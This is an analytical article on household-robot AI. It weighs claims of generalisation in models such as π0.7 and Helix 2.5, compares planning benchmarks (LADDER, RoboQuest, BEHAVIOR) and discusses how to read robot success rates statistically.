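After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes from a home in which a robot had handled an air fryer. The robot pushed the basket in during one episode and placed it on the counter in the other. The company also found examples in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings made with a different arm. It considered these recordings quite different from what its own robot did.

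The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID clip that Physical Intelligence published, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. With a sweet potato in place of the bottle, the clip would show most of the supposedly new task. The article compares this to data contamination in language models, where a test result looks like evidence of reasoning until someone finds the answer in the training data.

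Ai and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen in a dataset this large, and that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations. But they argue that compositional generalisation means remixing, and that a user has no reason to care about the difference if the job gets done.

The reply is fair where the model did recombine what it had learned. But opening an air fryer and putting in a potato instead of a bottle is closer to substitution than to recombination, and the difference matters to a user whose next appliance is not in the data. Someone could test this by removing the air fryer recordings, retraining the model and seeing whether the robot still succeeds. In a broader experiment, Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced performance on some short unseen tasks much more than removing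 a random 20%. Variety clearly helps, but the varied data is also the most likely to contain a near match to an unusual task, so the experiment can't separate recombination from recall.

The shirt test is better evidence of composition. When people folded shirts with the smaller robot, they often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. There was no laundry data for the UR5e that it could have copied this from. It may have combined a grip learned from other tasks with the same arms and an order of folds learned from the smaller robot, which would be composition in the proper sense.

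π0.7 probably recombines skills, but not reliably. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. All these figures come from the company's own tests.

Commercial users still don't rely on recombination alone. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how early customers worked. They collected demonstrations, trained the model on them, tested it and used the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One company, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of machine parts after only four days of this task-specific training.

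### What one network removes and what it hides

When a modular robot sees a glass and its reflection, its vision software may pass on only its best guess of the glass's position. In π0.7, the action expert can use everything the backbone has computed, including signs that the position is uncertain. π0.7 also avoids some mismatches between modules, such as grasps that OK-Robot's arm could not reach, because it outputs movements for the arm it is controlling.

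The greatest gain is with soft materials and contact. The π models fold laundry without anyone having written a model of cloth.

A less visible problem is that a model can have access to uncertain information and still use it badly. Suppose the people who gave the demonstrations always reached straight for the glass because they could see where it was. When the robot faces the reflection, flow matching may send its hand left on some attempts and right on others. The robot will move its camera for a better look only if demonstrations or rewards have taught it to.

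The parts of the system still run at different speeds. The robot may follow a chunk of actions for half a second, during which a hand moving at ten centimetres a second travels five centimetres. A subgoal image can be several seconds old, so, like a modular planner's data, it may show the glass standing in the rack after the real one has tipped over. Contact is even harder to track, because the model's inputs are images and joint positions, with no direct measurement of touch.

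A learned model also has no obvious place for a rule such as HERB's about keeping a mug upright, and π0.7 does not separately check whether a plate will fit in the rack. It has to learn both behaviors from its data, and nobody can inspect the weights to confirm that it has. Its makers could still add limits on force and speed, but that would mean using modules again.

Errors still compound across jobs when a robot uses a single network. A robot that succeeds at 60 to 80% of unfamiliar jobs would complete five independent jobs in a row only 8 to 33% of the time.

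Faults are also harder to fix than in a modular robot, because engineers usually have to change the data and retrain the network. Amin and colleagues trained a robot to stop folding an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. Correcting this one mistake took two rounds of 600 attempts each, after which the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

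## Can a general reasoning model do a robot's planning?

π0.7 loaded an air fryer much better when a person told it what to do step by step. A general reasoning model could take over the coach's job, and each new model might then improve robots without any new robot data. Tests from 2026 suggest that this works only in part. The models are good at splitting a clear instruction into steps, but much worse at noticing what they still need to find out, and good steps do not make the robot's hand more skilful.

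### From SayCan to layered robots

The idea became prominent in 2022 with Google's SayCan. The robot had a library of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separate network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process to choose the next one.

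Suppose the owner wants a glass fetched from a table across the room. Picking up the glass might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because the glass is out of reach. Driving to the table might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.06 for picking up the glass and 0.27 for driving, so the robot drives first. The language model received no images, and only the success estimates reflected conditions in the actual room.

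Later designs added layers that run at different speeds. The reason, according to Figure's *Helix*, is that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while policies that control movement are fast but not general. In the first version of Helix, a reasoning layer called System 2 ran seven to nine times a second. A much smaller visual policy, System 1, ran 200 times a second using the latest output from System 2, so it issued 22 to 29 commands for each System 2 update.

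In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure adds a third layer, System 0, which controls balance and contact across the whole body 1,000 times a second. System 1 still runs 200 times a second and now sets targets for every joint, including the legs. Figure does not give a rate for System 2 in this version. In a four-minute video, the robot empties a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, reloads the machine and starts it, without human help. Figure counts 61 actions but doesn't report how many attempts it made. A robot that got 97% of its actions right would complete all 61 about once in six attempts.

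The layers of Helix pass information as lists of numbers, in a format learned during joint training. Figure therefore can't simply replace System 2 with the newest general model, because System 1 was not trained to use its output. Robots can benefit quickly from progress in general AI only if their planner is replaceable.

### HomeBody

Gu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and Caltech, asked whether a robot still needs a learned policy between the reasoning model and its skills now that models such as GPT-6 Astra are so capable. In *HomeBody*, they removed that layer, so Astra directly calls the skills of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot.

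The robot first explored a kitchen it had never seen. Astra chose where it should go, and the robot recorded video, depth images, laser scans and the positions of its own joints. Astra then used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. Together with stored images, this copy serves as the robot's spatial memory, so Astra's plans can account for things the cameras can't currently see.

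The robot can navigate, pick up an object, put it down, open a drawer and take something out of it. It opens a drawer by lining itself up with the handle, hooking it and walking backwards. Each skill takes a target and returns a result, so Astra can change its next step if something fails. Nobody collected training data in this kitchen or trained an extra policy for it, but people did have to build the skills.

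Huh and colleagues show their robot doing two jobs on video. In one, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asks for medicine without saying where it is. The robot uses its stored images to find the drawer, opens it with its right hand, gives the person the medicine and throws away a carton with its left.

These videos show that a general model can run a humanoid robot through a job with several steps in a new room, but not how reliably. They also don't compare HomeBody with a similar robot that has a learned policy in the middle, so the team's own question remains open. The robot was also slow at times. The clip of it taking an object from a drawer is labelled 14× and 4×, apparently the playback speeds, and ten seconds at 14× would be more than two minutes of real time.

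*Being-0* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) still used a connecting model between a humanoid's planner and its skills. Better general models may have made such a connector unnecessary, but HomeBody's detailed map of the room may also do some of the connector's work.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind released a planning model for other people's robots on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, with extra training on physical reasoning. It takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, so to move anything it has to call a tool that a developer has connected, such as a vision-language-action model or a navigation program.

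Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, whether its plans were carried out by a learned policy on a real robot, a learned policy in simulation or a person operating the robot remotely. The human operator makes the test more informative because a skilled person seldom fumbles an object, so most of the remaining failures should come from the planner.

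The model also has to estimate how much of a task is done. When Hansen and Xu divided progress into five equal bands, the model chose the right one for 57.4% of video frames, against 20% for random guessing. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a mug takes six seconds to fill, that error would overfill or underfill it by about a sixth. All these figures come from Google's own tests.

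*LADDER* (2026), an outside benchmark of long manipulation jobs, reports a similar pattern. ER 2 split instructions into the right steps 90.3% of the time. It correctly identified 97.8% of unfinished steps, but only 54.0% of finished ones. A robot that relied on these judgements would often repeat work it had already done. The test used separate frames, so a model designed for continuous video might do better on a robot.

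ER 2's special training gave it no visible advantage at splitting instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, scored 91.0%. These differences are well within the margin of error. Keeping track of the scene was harder for nearly every model; the best score was 70.8%, and Astra scored only 53.2%.

### Which errors come from planning?

The most direct way to separate planning errors from execution errors is to give a robot a perfect plan and count how often it still fails. *LADDER* does this in simulation, with 145 jobs of one to ten pick-and-place steps. Most of the longer jobs add steps to a shorter job in the same scene, so a lower success rate on the longer jobs is mainly due to their length.

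| What does the planning | What moves the arm | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the policy receives the full instruction | Learned policy | About 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also checks each step | Learned policy | 25.0% |
| The simulator, with correct steps and perfect checks | Learned policy | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ready-made movement routines | 40.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ready-made movement routines | 62.0% |

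At first, planning more than doubled the learned policy's success rate on two-step jobs, from 26.9% to 58.4%. A model gave the policy one step at a time and checked the result. Without that model, the policy completed 85.4% of one-step jobs, so it would have completed about 73% of two-step jobs if the two steps were independent. It evidently had trouble with the longer instruction itself.

But replacing that model with a perfect planner and checker added less than five percentage points overall. Replacing the learned policy with ready-made routines, while keeping Gemini 3.7 Flash as the planner, added 15 points. The simulator gave the routines exact depth measurements, which was an unfair advantage. The clock also stopped while any model was computing. In tests on two real robots, a planner that checked each step raised success on jobs of two to five steps from 1.2% and 5.6% to between 31.0%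 and 58.3%.

Real robots also often fail in carrying out a plan rather than in making it. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) classifies 65 failures of one such layered system. It attributes 87.7% to carrying out the action, such as knocking an apple away while trying to grasp it, and only one (1.5%) to splitting the job into steps. In *WatchAct* (2026), the π0.5 policy received the correct plan but still sometimes picked the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place.

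StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that instead removed the robot's arm. Astra could move simulated objects directly along any path it chose, though they still stopped when they hit something and settled under gravity at the end. Averaged over five kinds of task, Astra succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% when it had to control the arm through the benchmark's standard interface. With the arm, its success rate on precision tasks fell from 65% to 2.5%.

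The company calls this difference the planning-execution gap, but the runs with the invisible hand also used the company's own control software, Auriga, and a higher reasoning setting. With the same software and setting but a simulated arm, Astra succeeded 59.2% of the time, about 41 percentage points short of perfect. Using the arm accounts for about 17 of those points. The other 24 remained even when the model could move objects without gripping them.

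Auriga shows the model a planned movement before the arm starts, stops the arm when it misses its target by more than the model allowed, and returns the measured error. With this information and more reasoning, Astra's success rate on precision tasks rose from 2.5% to 50%. Part of the apparent lack of manual skill was therefore a lack of information about what the arm would do and had just done. On another simulated benchmark, Auriga completed 73.2% of household tasks without a learned policy, compared with 59.2% and 56.4% for two agents that could use one. These results give HomeBody's approach some support, although the company ran the tests itself and the simulation pauses while the model inspects a planned movement.

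In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about planning. In each of their ten simulated kitchen tasks, the robot must discover something hidden, such as which drawer holds an object or which parcel has an odd weight. Astra scored best but succeeded in only 23.2% of attempts. Yet when the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested the skills needed one at a time, it succeeded in 80%.

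For the three best models, failed movements caused only 18 to 21% of failures, while missing evidence or wrong decisions caused 66 to 74%. Most often, the robot never opened the drawer, cabinet or box where an object was hidden, even though the hiding place had typically appeared in its camera images five or more times. In the task of finding the parcel with the odd weight, the robot also decided too early. Of the wrong parcels it put in the box, 71 to 84% went in before the weighings could have shown whether they were odd.

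The results disagree because the benchmarks test different kinds of planning. In *LADDER*, the objects lie on a table and the instruction names nearly all of them, so the planner only has to order the steps. The tasks in *RoboQuest* are closer to clearing a real table, where the robot should look into the mug before tipping it and check whether the dishwasher is already full. General models have nearly mastered ordering steps, but they often act before gathering the information they need.

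### What a planner cannot ask for or see

A planner that works through a skill library can use only the skills in it. HomeBody could probably gather the five dishes, but it has no skill for opening a dishwasher. Its drawer skill pulls a handle straight back, while a dishwasher door swings down. Even if Astra's plan correctly included opening the door first, HomeBody couldn't carry out that step.

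Developers can avoid this limit by letting the model command the arm directly, as in *RoboQuest*, but then the model has to make many more decisions. Astra needed 19 on average to pick up one object and put it on a counter. If each decision took five seconds, the robot would need more than a minute and a half of decision time per dish and about eight minutes for all five. An owner might accept that delay, but the model would respond far too late to a slipping plate. Direct control is also expensive. The 2,500 attempts in *RoboQuest* cost $21,352 and produced about 313 successes, or roughly $68 per success.

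The planner also needs accurate information about its skills. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) describes a skill that, according to its instructions, would reopen the gripper after pressing a button. The gripper never reopened, so the model, reasoning sensibly from false information, pressed the button again.

Even an accurate failure report can come too late to show where the mistake was. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested agents that revise a robot's program after it fails. In a tool-hanging task, the agent kept changing the final reaching movement because the failure became visible there, and the robot succeeded only 7% of the time. With a separate report on each skill, the agent could identify an earlier error, and the success rate rose to 90%.

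Skills that work separately can fail in a chain. To address this, *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) recommends writing a contract for each skill and checking the result before the next one starts, much as classical planners use preconditions and effects. General models have made plans much easier to produce, but engineers still have to describe accurately what the robot can do.

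None of this improves the robot's grip. In *RoboQuest*'s separate tests of opening a drawer or cabinet, the robot touched the handle 75 to 85% of the time but got the drawer or cabinet open only 30 to 60% of the time. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which paired an earlier Google planner with a learned policy, reported progress in reasoning and generalisation but no improvement in dexterity over the previous generation.

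### Does the planner need to know about force?

One explanation for these results is that planning is largely solved for jobs with clear instructions and visible objects, and robots now mainly need better skills to do them. *LADDER* supports this, since even a perfect planner would help little with such jobs. *RoboQuest* is evidence against extending the explanation to all jobs, since models with adequate skills still failed most of its tasks.

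The three best models in that benchmark had fairly similar scores on the separate skill tests, at 80%, 81% and 72%. But Astra completed about 1.7 times as many full tasks as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 81% on the skill tests. Better reasoning can therefore make a robot more useful without improving its movements, as long as the movements are already good enough.

Another explanation is that physical planning requires knowledge of contact and force, which text and images mostly leave out. ER 2 has no direct input for force. Figure says System 1 takes input from fingertip sensors that can detect three grams, but describes System 2 in terms of scenes and language. If dried soup sticks a bowl to a plate, the sensors could detect the extra weight before a camera showed the plate rising. A planner without that signal might not detect the problem until both dishes were in the air.

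The nearest evidence in *RoboQuest* is that 7 to 13% of failures came from side effects, where an action succeeded but disturbed something important. For example, some mugs had a label underneath and loose balls inside, and the robot often tipped them to read the label without first securing the balls. An empty bowl was nearby to hold the balls, but each of the three best models used it in only two to eight of its 50 attempts.

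The models probably failed to apply their knowledge of physics at the right moment rather than lacking it, since many texts describe things falling out of tipped containers. The researchers could not tell whether a given side effect came from poor foresight or an accidental collision.

Astra could also learn how an unfamiliar mechanism worked by trying it. It opened a puzzle box in 94.4% of attempts when it could see how the bolts blocked one another, and in 96.4% when a cover hid this and it had to test the bolts. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94.4% to 36.8% with the cover on, often because it kept pulling a blocked bolt. A general model can evidently discover some physical constraints from visible results alone, so it does not need a sense of force for all physical planning. The argument for force sensing is stronger for objects that give little visible warning before they slip or bruise,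 such as a wet plate or a ripe strawberry. Researchers could test this by running the same planner on such objects with and without force readings and comparing the steps it chooses.

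## How often do robots succeed in homes they have never seen?

In 2026, two American companies, Figure and Sunday, tested their robots in homes that were not in the training data. Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its attempts at three chores, while Sunday's mobile household robot, Memo, folded 99.1% of the garments it tried. Comparing these results directly would be misleading because the companies used very different test rules.

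### How to read a success rate

A company could truthfully report that its robot clears tables successfully 90% of the time even if it tested the robot only in familiar kitchens. The most important thing to find out is therefore what was new to the robot, which could be the kitchen, the dishes, the task or nothing at all. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports results for a version of the company's model that learned to fold clothes without pretraining, the broad training that normally comes before training on a particular task. It succeeded in 96% of trials in the environments where Sunday had collected its folding data, but in only 14% of trials with new environments, objects and arrangements.

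Developers call a test zero-shot if the robot was not trained on data from the test setting. They may mean only that the home was new, and the robot may have practised the same chore thousands of times elsewhere.

Results also depend on which trials testers choose to run and show. A robot that clears the table 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one perfect video in ten attempts. Even if testers show every attempt, they can make the task easier, as OK-Robot's did when they cleared away clutter and left out unsuitable objects.

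Scoring rules can change a result just as much. If a robot always puts away four of five dishes and drops the fifth, its average task progress is 80% but its whole-task success rate is zero. A robot with no time limit can keep retrying, so testers should set one or at least report how long the job took. If a person frees a stuck gripper, the trial should count as a failure, because otherwise the success rate includes the person's work.

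A company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result. It can limit the effect of that interest by fixing the rules in advance, not telling graders which software version they are judging, and publishing the videos, but it still chooses which chores to test.

### Figure's 30 rented homes

Figure published its test of Helix 2.5, the successor to the Helix 02 model, on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

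The robots had learnt all three chores beforehand. Helix 2.5 started with Index, which Figure's *Introducing Index* describes as a large collection of human behaviour gathered through an app. Figure then fine-tuned the model separately for each chore with data from other places. The homes and objects in the test were new. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began. An AI model, and then human reviewers, checked that none of these objects appeared in the fine-tuning data. The robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

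The general pretraining was less strictly separate from the test. Infobae reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index, so the model had probably learnt from many recordings of people making beds and folding towels. The test is still valid, because people also bring experience of familiar chores to homes they haven't seen before. But the robots were transferring familiar chores to new places, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar chore.

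The scoring was strict:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- It had to fold each towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another, and put it in a basket. The limit was three minutes per towel.
- To make a bed, it had to bring both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet out. It had one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

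Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the results from Figure's chart and adds that a towel trial succeeded only if the robot finished all four towels.

| Chore | With pretraining on Index | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
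| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The policies without pretraining had the same design and fine-tuning data, but started from random weights. Figure's text and many news reports give their overall success rate as 9%. The counts in the chart give 8.3%, as Park points out, but the difference is too small to matter. Pretraining raised the number of successes nearly sevenfold. Because nothing else differed and the evaluation was blind, the comparison is good evidence that pretraining caused the improvement.

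The overall rate of 56% is less certain than 420 trials might suggest. For n independent trials with a success rate p, a rough 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.564 and n = 420, this gives 0.564 ± 0.047, or about 52% to 61%. But the trials took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 per home, and trials in the same home are not independent. For example, if there is hardly any space around a bed, the robot will have trouble every time it makes that bed.

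Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (always the same). If ρ were 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3 times as large. The interval would then be about 1.5 times as wide and run from 49% to 64%. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, the 420 trials would contain no more information than 30, and the interval would run from 39% to 74%. The true value of ρ is probably much closer to 0.1 than to 1, but results for each home would be needed to estimate it.

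No formula can correct for the choice of homes. All 30 were rentals in one part of California, and a rented home is probably emptier than one where a family has lived for ten years.

The low score for toys is consistent with a high success rate on each toy. If the robot dealt with each toy independently and succeeded 94% of the time, it would put away all 14 in about 42% of trials, close to the 40% that Figure reported. By the same reasoning, 62% for four towels corresponds to about 89% for each towel. A parent might be quite happy with a robot that puts away 13 toys out of 14, but the success rate for the whole task is more relevant to someone who wants to leave the house and come back to a finished job.

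Figure also released about four hours of video. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report, describes a robot that failed to pick up its last object, changed its angle and tried again. Tidying that room took about a minute and a half, while folding four towels took over five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours, so the video presumably shows only some of the trials. The video is still much better evidence than the four-minute film of Helix 02 emptying a dishwasher.

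Helix 02 was trained on data collected in the places where it would work. In Figure's comparison, Helix 2.5 worked in unfamiliar homes and matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task-specific data. If this result holds up, it removes one of the larger obstacles to a household product, since nobody would have to collect training data in each customer's kitchen.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's own warning that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed, and that a household product would have to complete its tasks almost perfectly.

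### Sunday's 785 garments

Sunday came much closer to that standard with a narrower job. In July 2026 it previewed ACT-2, the model that controls Memo. In each attempt, Memo had to take one garment from a pile or basket, fold it and add it to a stack. It succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts. As in Figure's test, the homes and objects were new, the chore was familiar, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

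Sunday calls this result a "Solve", its proposed standard for reporting progress in robotics. The three components of a Solve are performance (success, quality and speed), scope (the range of homes, objects and starting conditions the claim covers) and adaptation cost (the extra data, training or human help each new home requires). ACT-2 required no adaptation. Sunday says it declared the scope and adaptation cost before the evaluation.

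The standard is a real improvement on the usual demonstration video, but the scope of the task also matters. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that a robot from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That rate is slightly higher than Memo's, but napkins are simple and uniform, while Memo handled everything from shorts to thick long-sleeved tops, in sizes from XXS to 8XL.

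However, the definition of a Solve requires "reliable performance" without giving a minimum, and a company can choose a scope that suits its robot. Sunday left out socks, underwear, bras and accessories, saying that people pair, sort or hang these instead of folding them. The test also began with clothes in a pile or a basket and ended with a stack, so it did not include emptying the dryer or putting the clothes away.

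Sunday's threshold for success was lower than Figure's. Sunday counted a fold as successful if the garment ended up folded and stacked without human help. Graders then rated its quality separately on a five-star scale, deducting one star if edges were more than two inches out of line. Of the 778 successful folds, 98.3% earned four or five stars and 73.8% earned five. Counting only five-star folds would have lowered the success rate from 99.1% to about 73%. Most people would accept a T-shirt with one sleeve sticking out a little, so 99.1% is a reasonable measure for a household, but it shouldn't be compared with Figure's result for towels, which had to meet a one-inch tolerance.

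If all 785 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 98.2% to 99.6%. Sunday breaks the results down by garment type, starting arrangement, robot position and bed-sheet colour, but not by home, so the correction for clustering that widened Figure's interval can't be applied here. Some of the categories are also small. Memo folded all seven sleeveless tops, but a robot with a true success rate of 65% would do that about once in 20 such seven-top tests.

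Sunday's own staff graded the attempts, and a second annotator reviewed each grade. The company put the evaluation videos online, so outsiders can check the grading.

### One chore or three?

Part of the gap between 99.1% and 56% comes from how the companies defined a trial. Each of Memo's trials involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to get all four towels right to pass. If Memo had to fold four garments in a row, its success rate would fall to about 96%. Figure's limit of three minutes per towel would reduce it further, because more than a tenth of Memo's successful folds took longer than that.

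Figure's chores also required more movement. Its robot had to search a room for toys and walk around a bed to straighten the duvet from the other side. Memo could do most of its work standing beside one bed, although it sometimes picked clothes up from the floor.

Even when Figure's towel result is converted to a rate per towel, its robot failed about 11% of the time, while Memo failed less than 1% of the time. The tests used different objects and standards, so the exact ratio means little, but a good part of the difference is probably real. A company that works on a single chore can run it hundreds of times, find the rare failures and train the model on them. Sunday says it improved ACT-2 this way, and argues that a robot that does every task with 60% reliability may be less useful than one that does a few valuable tasks reliably.

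At a 62% success rate, someone has to check the towels every time. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold a load of 20 garments without a failure about five times in six. The load would take roughly 46 minutes, which is slow, but the owner can be elsewhere while Memo works.

The largest open question is whether a robot can do a chore it was not trained for. Embodied hard AI also needs this breadth, but neither test measured it. Figure used three specialist policies, one for each chore, all with the same pretraining. Sunday says its base model is also learning to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but it has not yet tested any of these against its own standard. The closest evidence on unfamiliar tasks is still π0.7's success rate of 60 to 80%, which Physical Intelligence measured itself.

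The companies also chose chores at which robots were already relatively good. When Rivière and Denain rated six household jobs in February 2026, they considered only laundry and tidying a bedroom (including making the bed) to be "validated in lab", meaning that robots had shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash had "significant limits" even in the lab, and cooking was at an early research stage. The robot's 56% success rate on towels, toys and beds is therefore probably higher than it would be on a random chore.

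Clearing the table is one of the harder cases. Rivière and Denain found that Figure's robot could load and unload a dishwasher, but only with larger items, not forks and knives. They also found no tests with dried food instead of fresh, or with a nearly full dishwasher.

### The Robot Olympics

Having somebody else set the tasks also keeps companies from choosing easy ones. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published his "Humanoid Olympic Games". Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he demonstrated the events himself. They began with tasks such as opening a door with a round doorknob, and the gold-medal events included using a key and buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt.

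Physical Intelligence took up the challenge in December, in what it called the Robot Olympics. Its robots could do hard tasks that Holson had chosen and published only a few months earlier, with an average success rate of about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. The company had collected new data for these tasks, though most of them needed less than nine hours of it.

Nine hours of data is very little compared with earlier robot learning, which suggests that developers can add a difficult skill within days. But the Olympics did not test how robots perform without such data, and an owner would not want to wait for a team to collect data on their front-door lock. A robot used a key in a lockbox and in a door, about five times as slowly as a person. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on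 those particular locks, and there was no demonstration of it opening a different one.

The Olympics tested how quickly a robot could learn a task chosen by an outsider, while Figure and Sunday tested how well a robot could do a familiar task in a new place. A robot that could do both would be much closer to embodied hard AI than any of these machines.

### Tests with outside rules

Academic benchmarks fix the scoring as well as the tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest built on the simulated activities of *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), scores robots with a Q-score, which gives partial credit, and a success rate, which counts only complete tasks.

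*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the entry that came second in the 2026 challenge. The gap between its two scores is small for some chores and enormous for others. These are examples from three rounds of the team's own validation runs:

| Simulated chore | Q-score | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Making microwave popcorn | 0.90–1.00 | 90–100% |
| Cooking hot dogs | 0.90 | 80–90% |
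| Reshelving library books | 0.87–0.93 | 70–80% |
| Putting away toys | 0.89–0.90 | 40–50% |
| Tidying a living room | 0.53–0.70 | 0–30% |
| Chopping wood | 0.35 | 0–10% |

The robot's Q-score, which gives partial credit, was about 90% for both cooking hot dogs and putting away toys, but it finished the hot dogs about twice as often. It usually achieved little or nothing when it failed to cook the hot dogs, whereas it had usually put most of the toys away when it failed at that chore. A company that reported only Q-scores could therefore make the robot seem equally reliable at both.

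*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system on the challenge's public test set. When collecting aluminium cans, the robot had an average Q-score of 0.85 but completed the job in only three of ten runs. It had a Q-score of 0.5 for both hanging pictures and spraying for bugs, but fully completed the first job five times and the second twice. Five successes in only ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so small differences between chores or systems may be due to chance.

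Like other simulations, the challenge only approximates cloth and friction, so a robot may do better or worse with real cloth and surfaces. Teams also know the chores in advance and can train for them, so the challenge measures reliability on a long list of known chores more than the ability to handle a new one.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) tested policies on real robots without fixing the tasks. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot, the one used to collect the DROID dataset, but each institution could test it in its own surroundings. They compared seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 paired trials. Atreya and colleagues found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site. Developers would also find it hard to train for tasks they can't predict.

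A ranking does not show how good the best policy is, though. Suppose evaluators count only the pairs of trials in which exactly one policy succeeds. If policy A succeeds 20% of the time and policy B 10%, A alone succeeds in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs and B alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 80%, A alone succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% and B alone in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The results are identical, although only the policies in the second case might be good enough to use.

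RoboChallenge, which started in October 2025, keeps real robots at a central site and lets outside teams run their models on a fixed set of tabletop tasks. Anyone can compare the resulting success rates, but they cover only tasks that developers can prepare for.

This kind of preparation can turn into memorisation. Researchers can check for this with a perturbation test, which changes small details of a familiar task. LIBERO-PRO, also from October 2025, moved or replaced objects and reworded instructions in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks scored as low as zero on the altered ones. Some still made the usual grasp after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object.

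Those models are now old, and π0.7 was much better at following instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. But a robot can still score highly on a fixed task by memorising movements, which makes the trials in unfamiliar homes more valuable. Figure scattered the toys differently each time and used objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data, so a memorised sequence of movements would have failed in almost every trial.

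### Do company and outside results agree?

Company and outside results agree best on jobs with many objects. Figure's robot put away all the toys in 40% of its trials, and the simulated robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge did so in 40 to 50%. These numbers are close by coincidence, since the robots, rooms and rules differed. But both robots probably handled about nine objects out of ten correctly, or slightly more, and still left at least half of their jobs unfinished.

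They also agree that success varies enormously between chores. The same system's success rate can be near 100% on a chore involving popcorn and near zero on one involving firewood. An average over a handful of chores therefore mostly reflects which ones the tester picked.

Older academic results for real homes suggest that Figure's progress is genuine. OK-Robot succeeded in 58.5% of its tasks in 2024, almost the same rate as Helix 2.5, but each task involved moving a single object, and the robot started with a scan of the room. Figure's robot apparently had a success rate of about 94% per toy without a scan. Even if Figure's tests were somewhat easier than they sound, this is a large improvement in two and a half years.

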